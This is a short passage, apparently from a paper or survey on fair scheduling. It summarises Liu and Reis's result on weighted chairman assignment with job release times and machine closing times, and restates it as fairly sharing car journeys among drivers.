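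In *Weighted Chairman Assignment*, Liu and Reis (2026) achieve a factor of three in the special case of jobs with release times and machines with closing times, where a machine can take any job released before it closes. Their algorithm relies on their proof of one case of the two-sided conjecture. In terms of the shared car journeys, anyone can drive any journey in this case, and a journey's weight doesn't depend on the driver. One can then assign the journeys so that, at every point in time, each person's total differs from their fair share by less than the largest weight.
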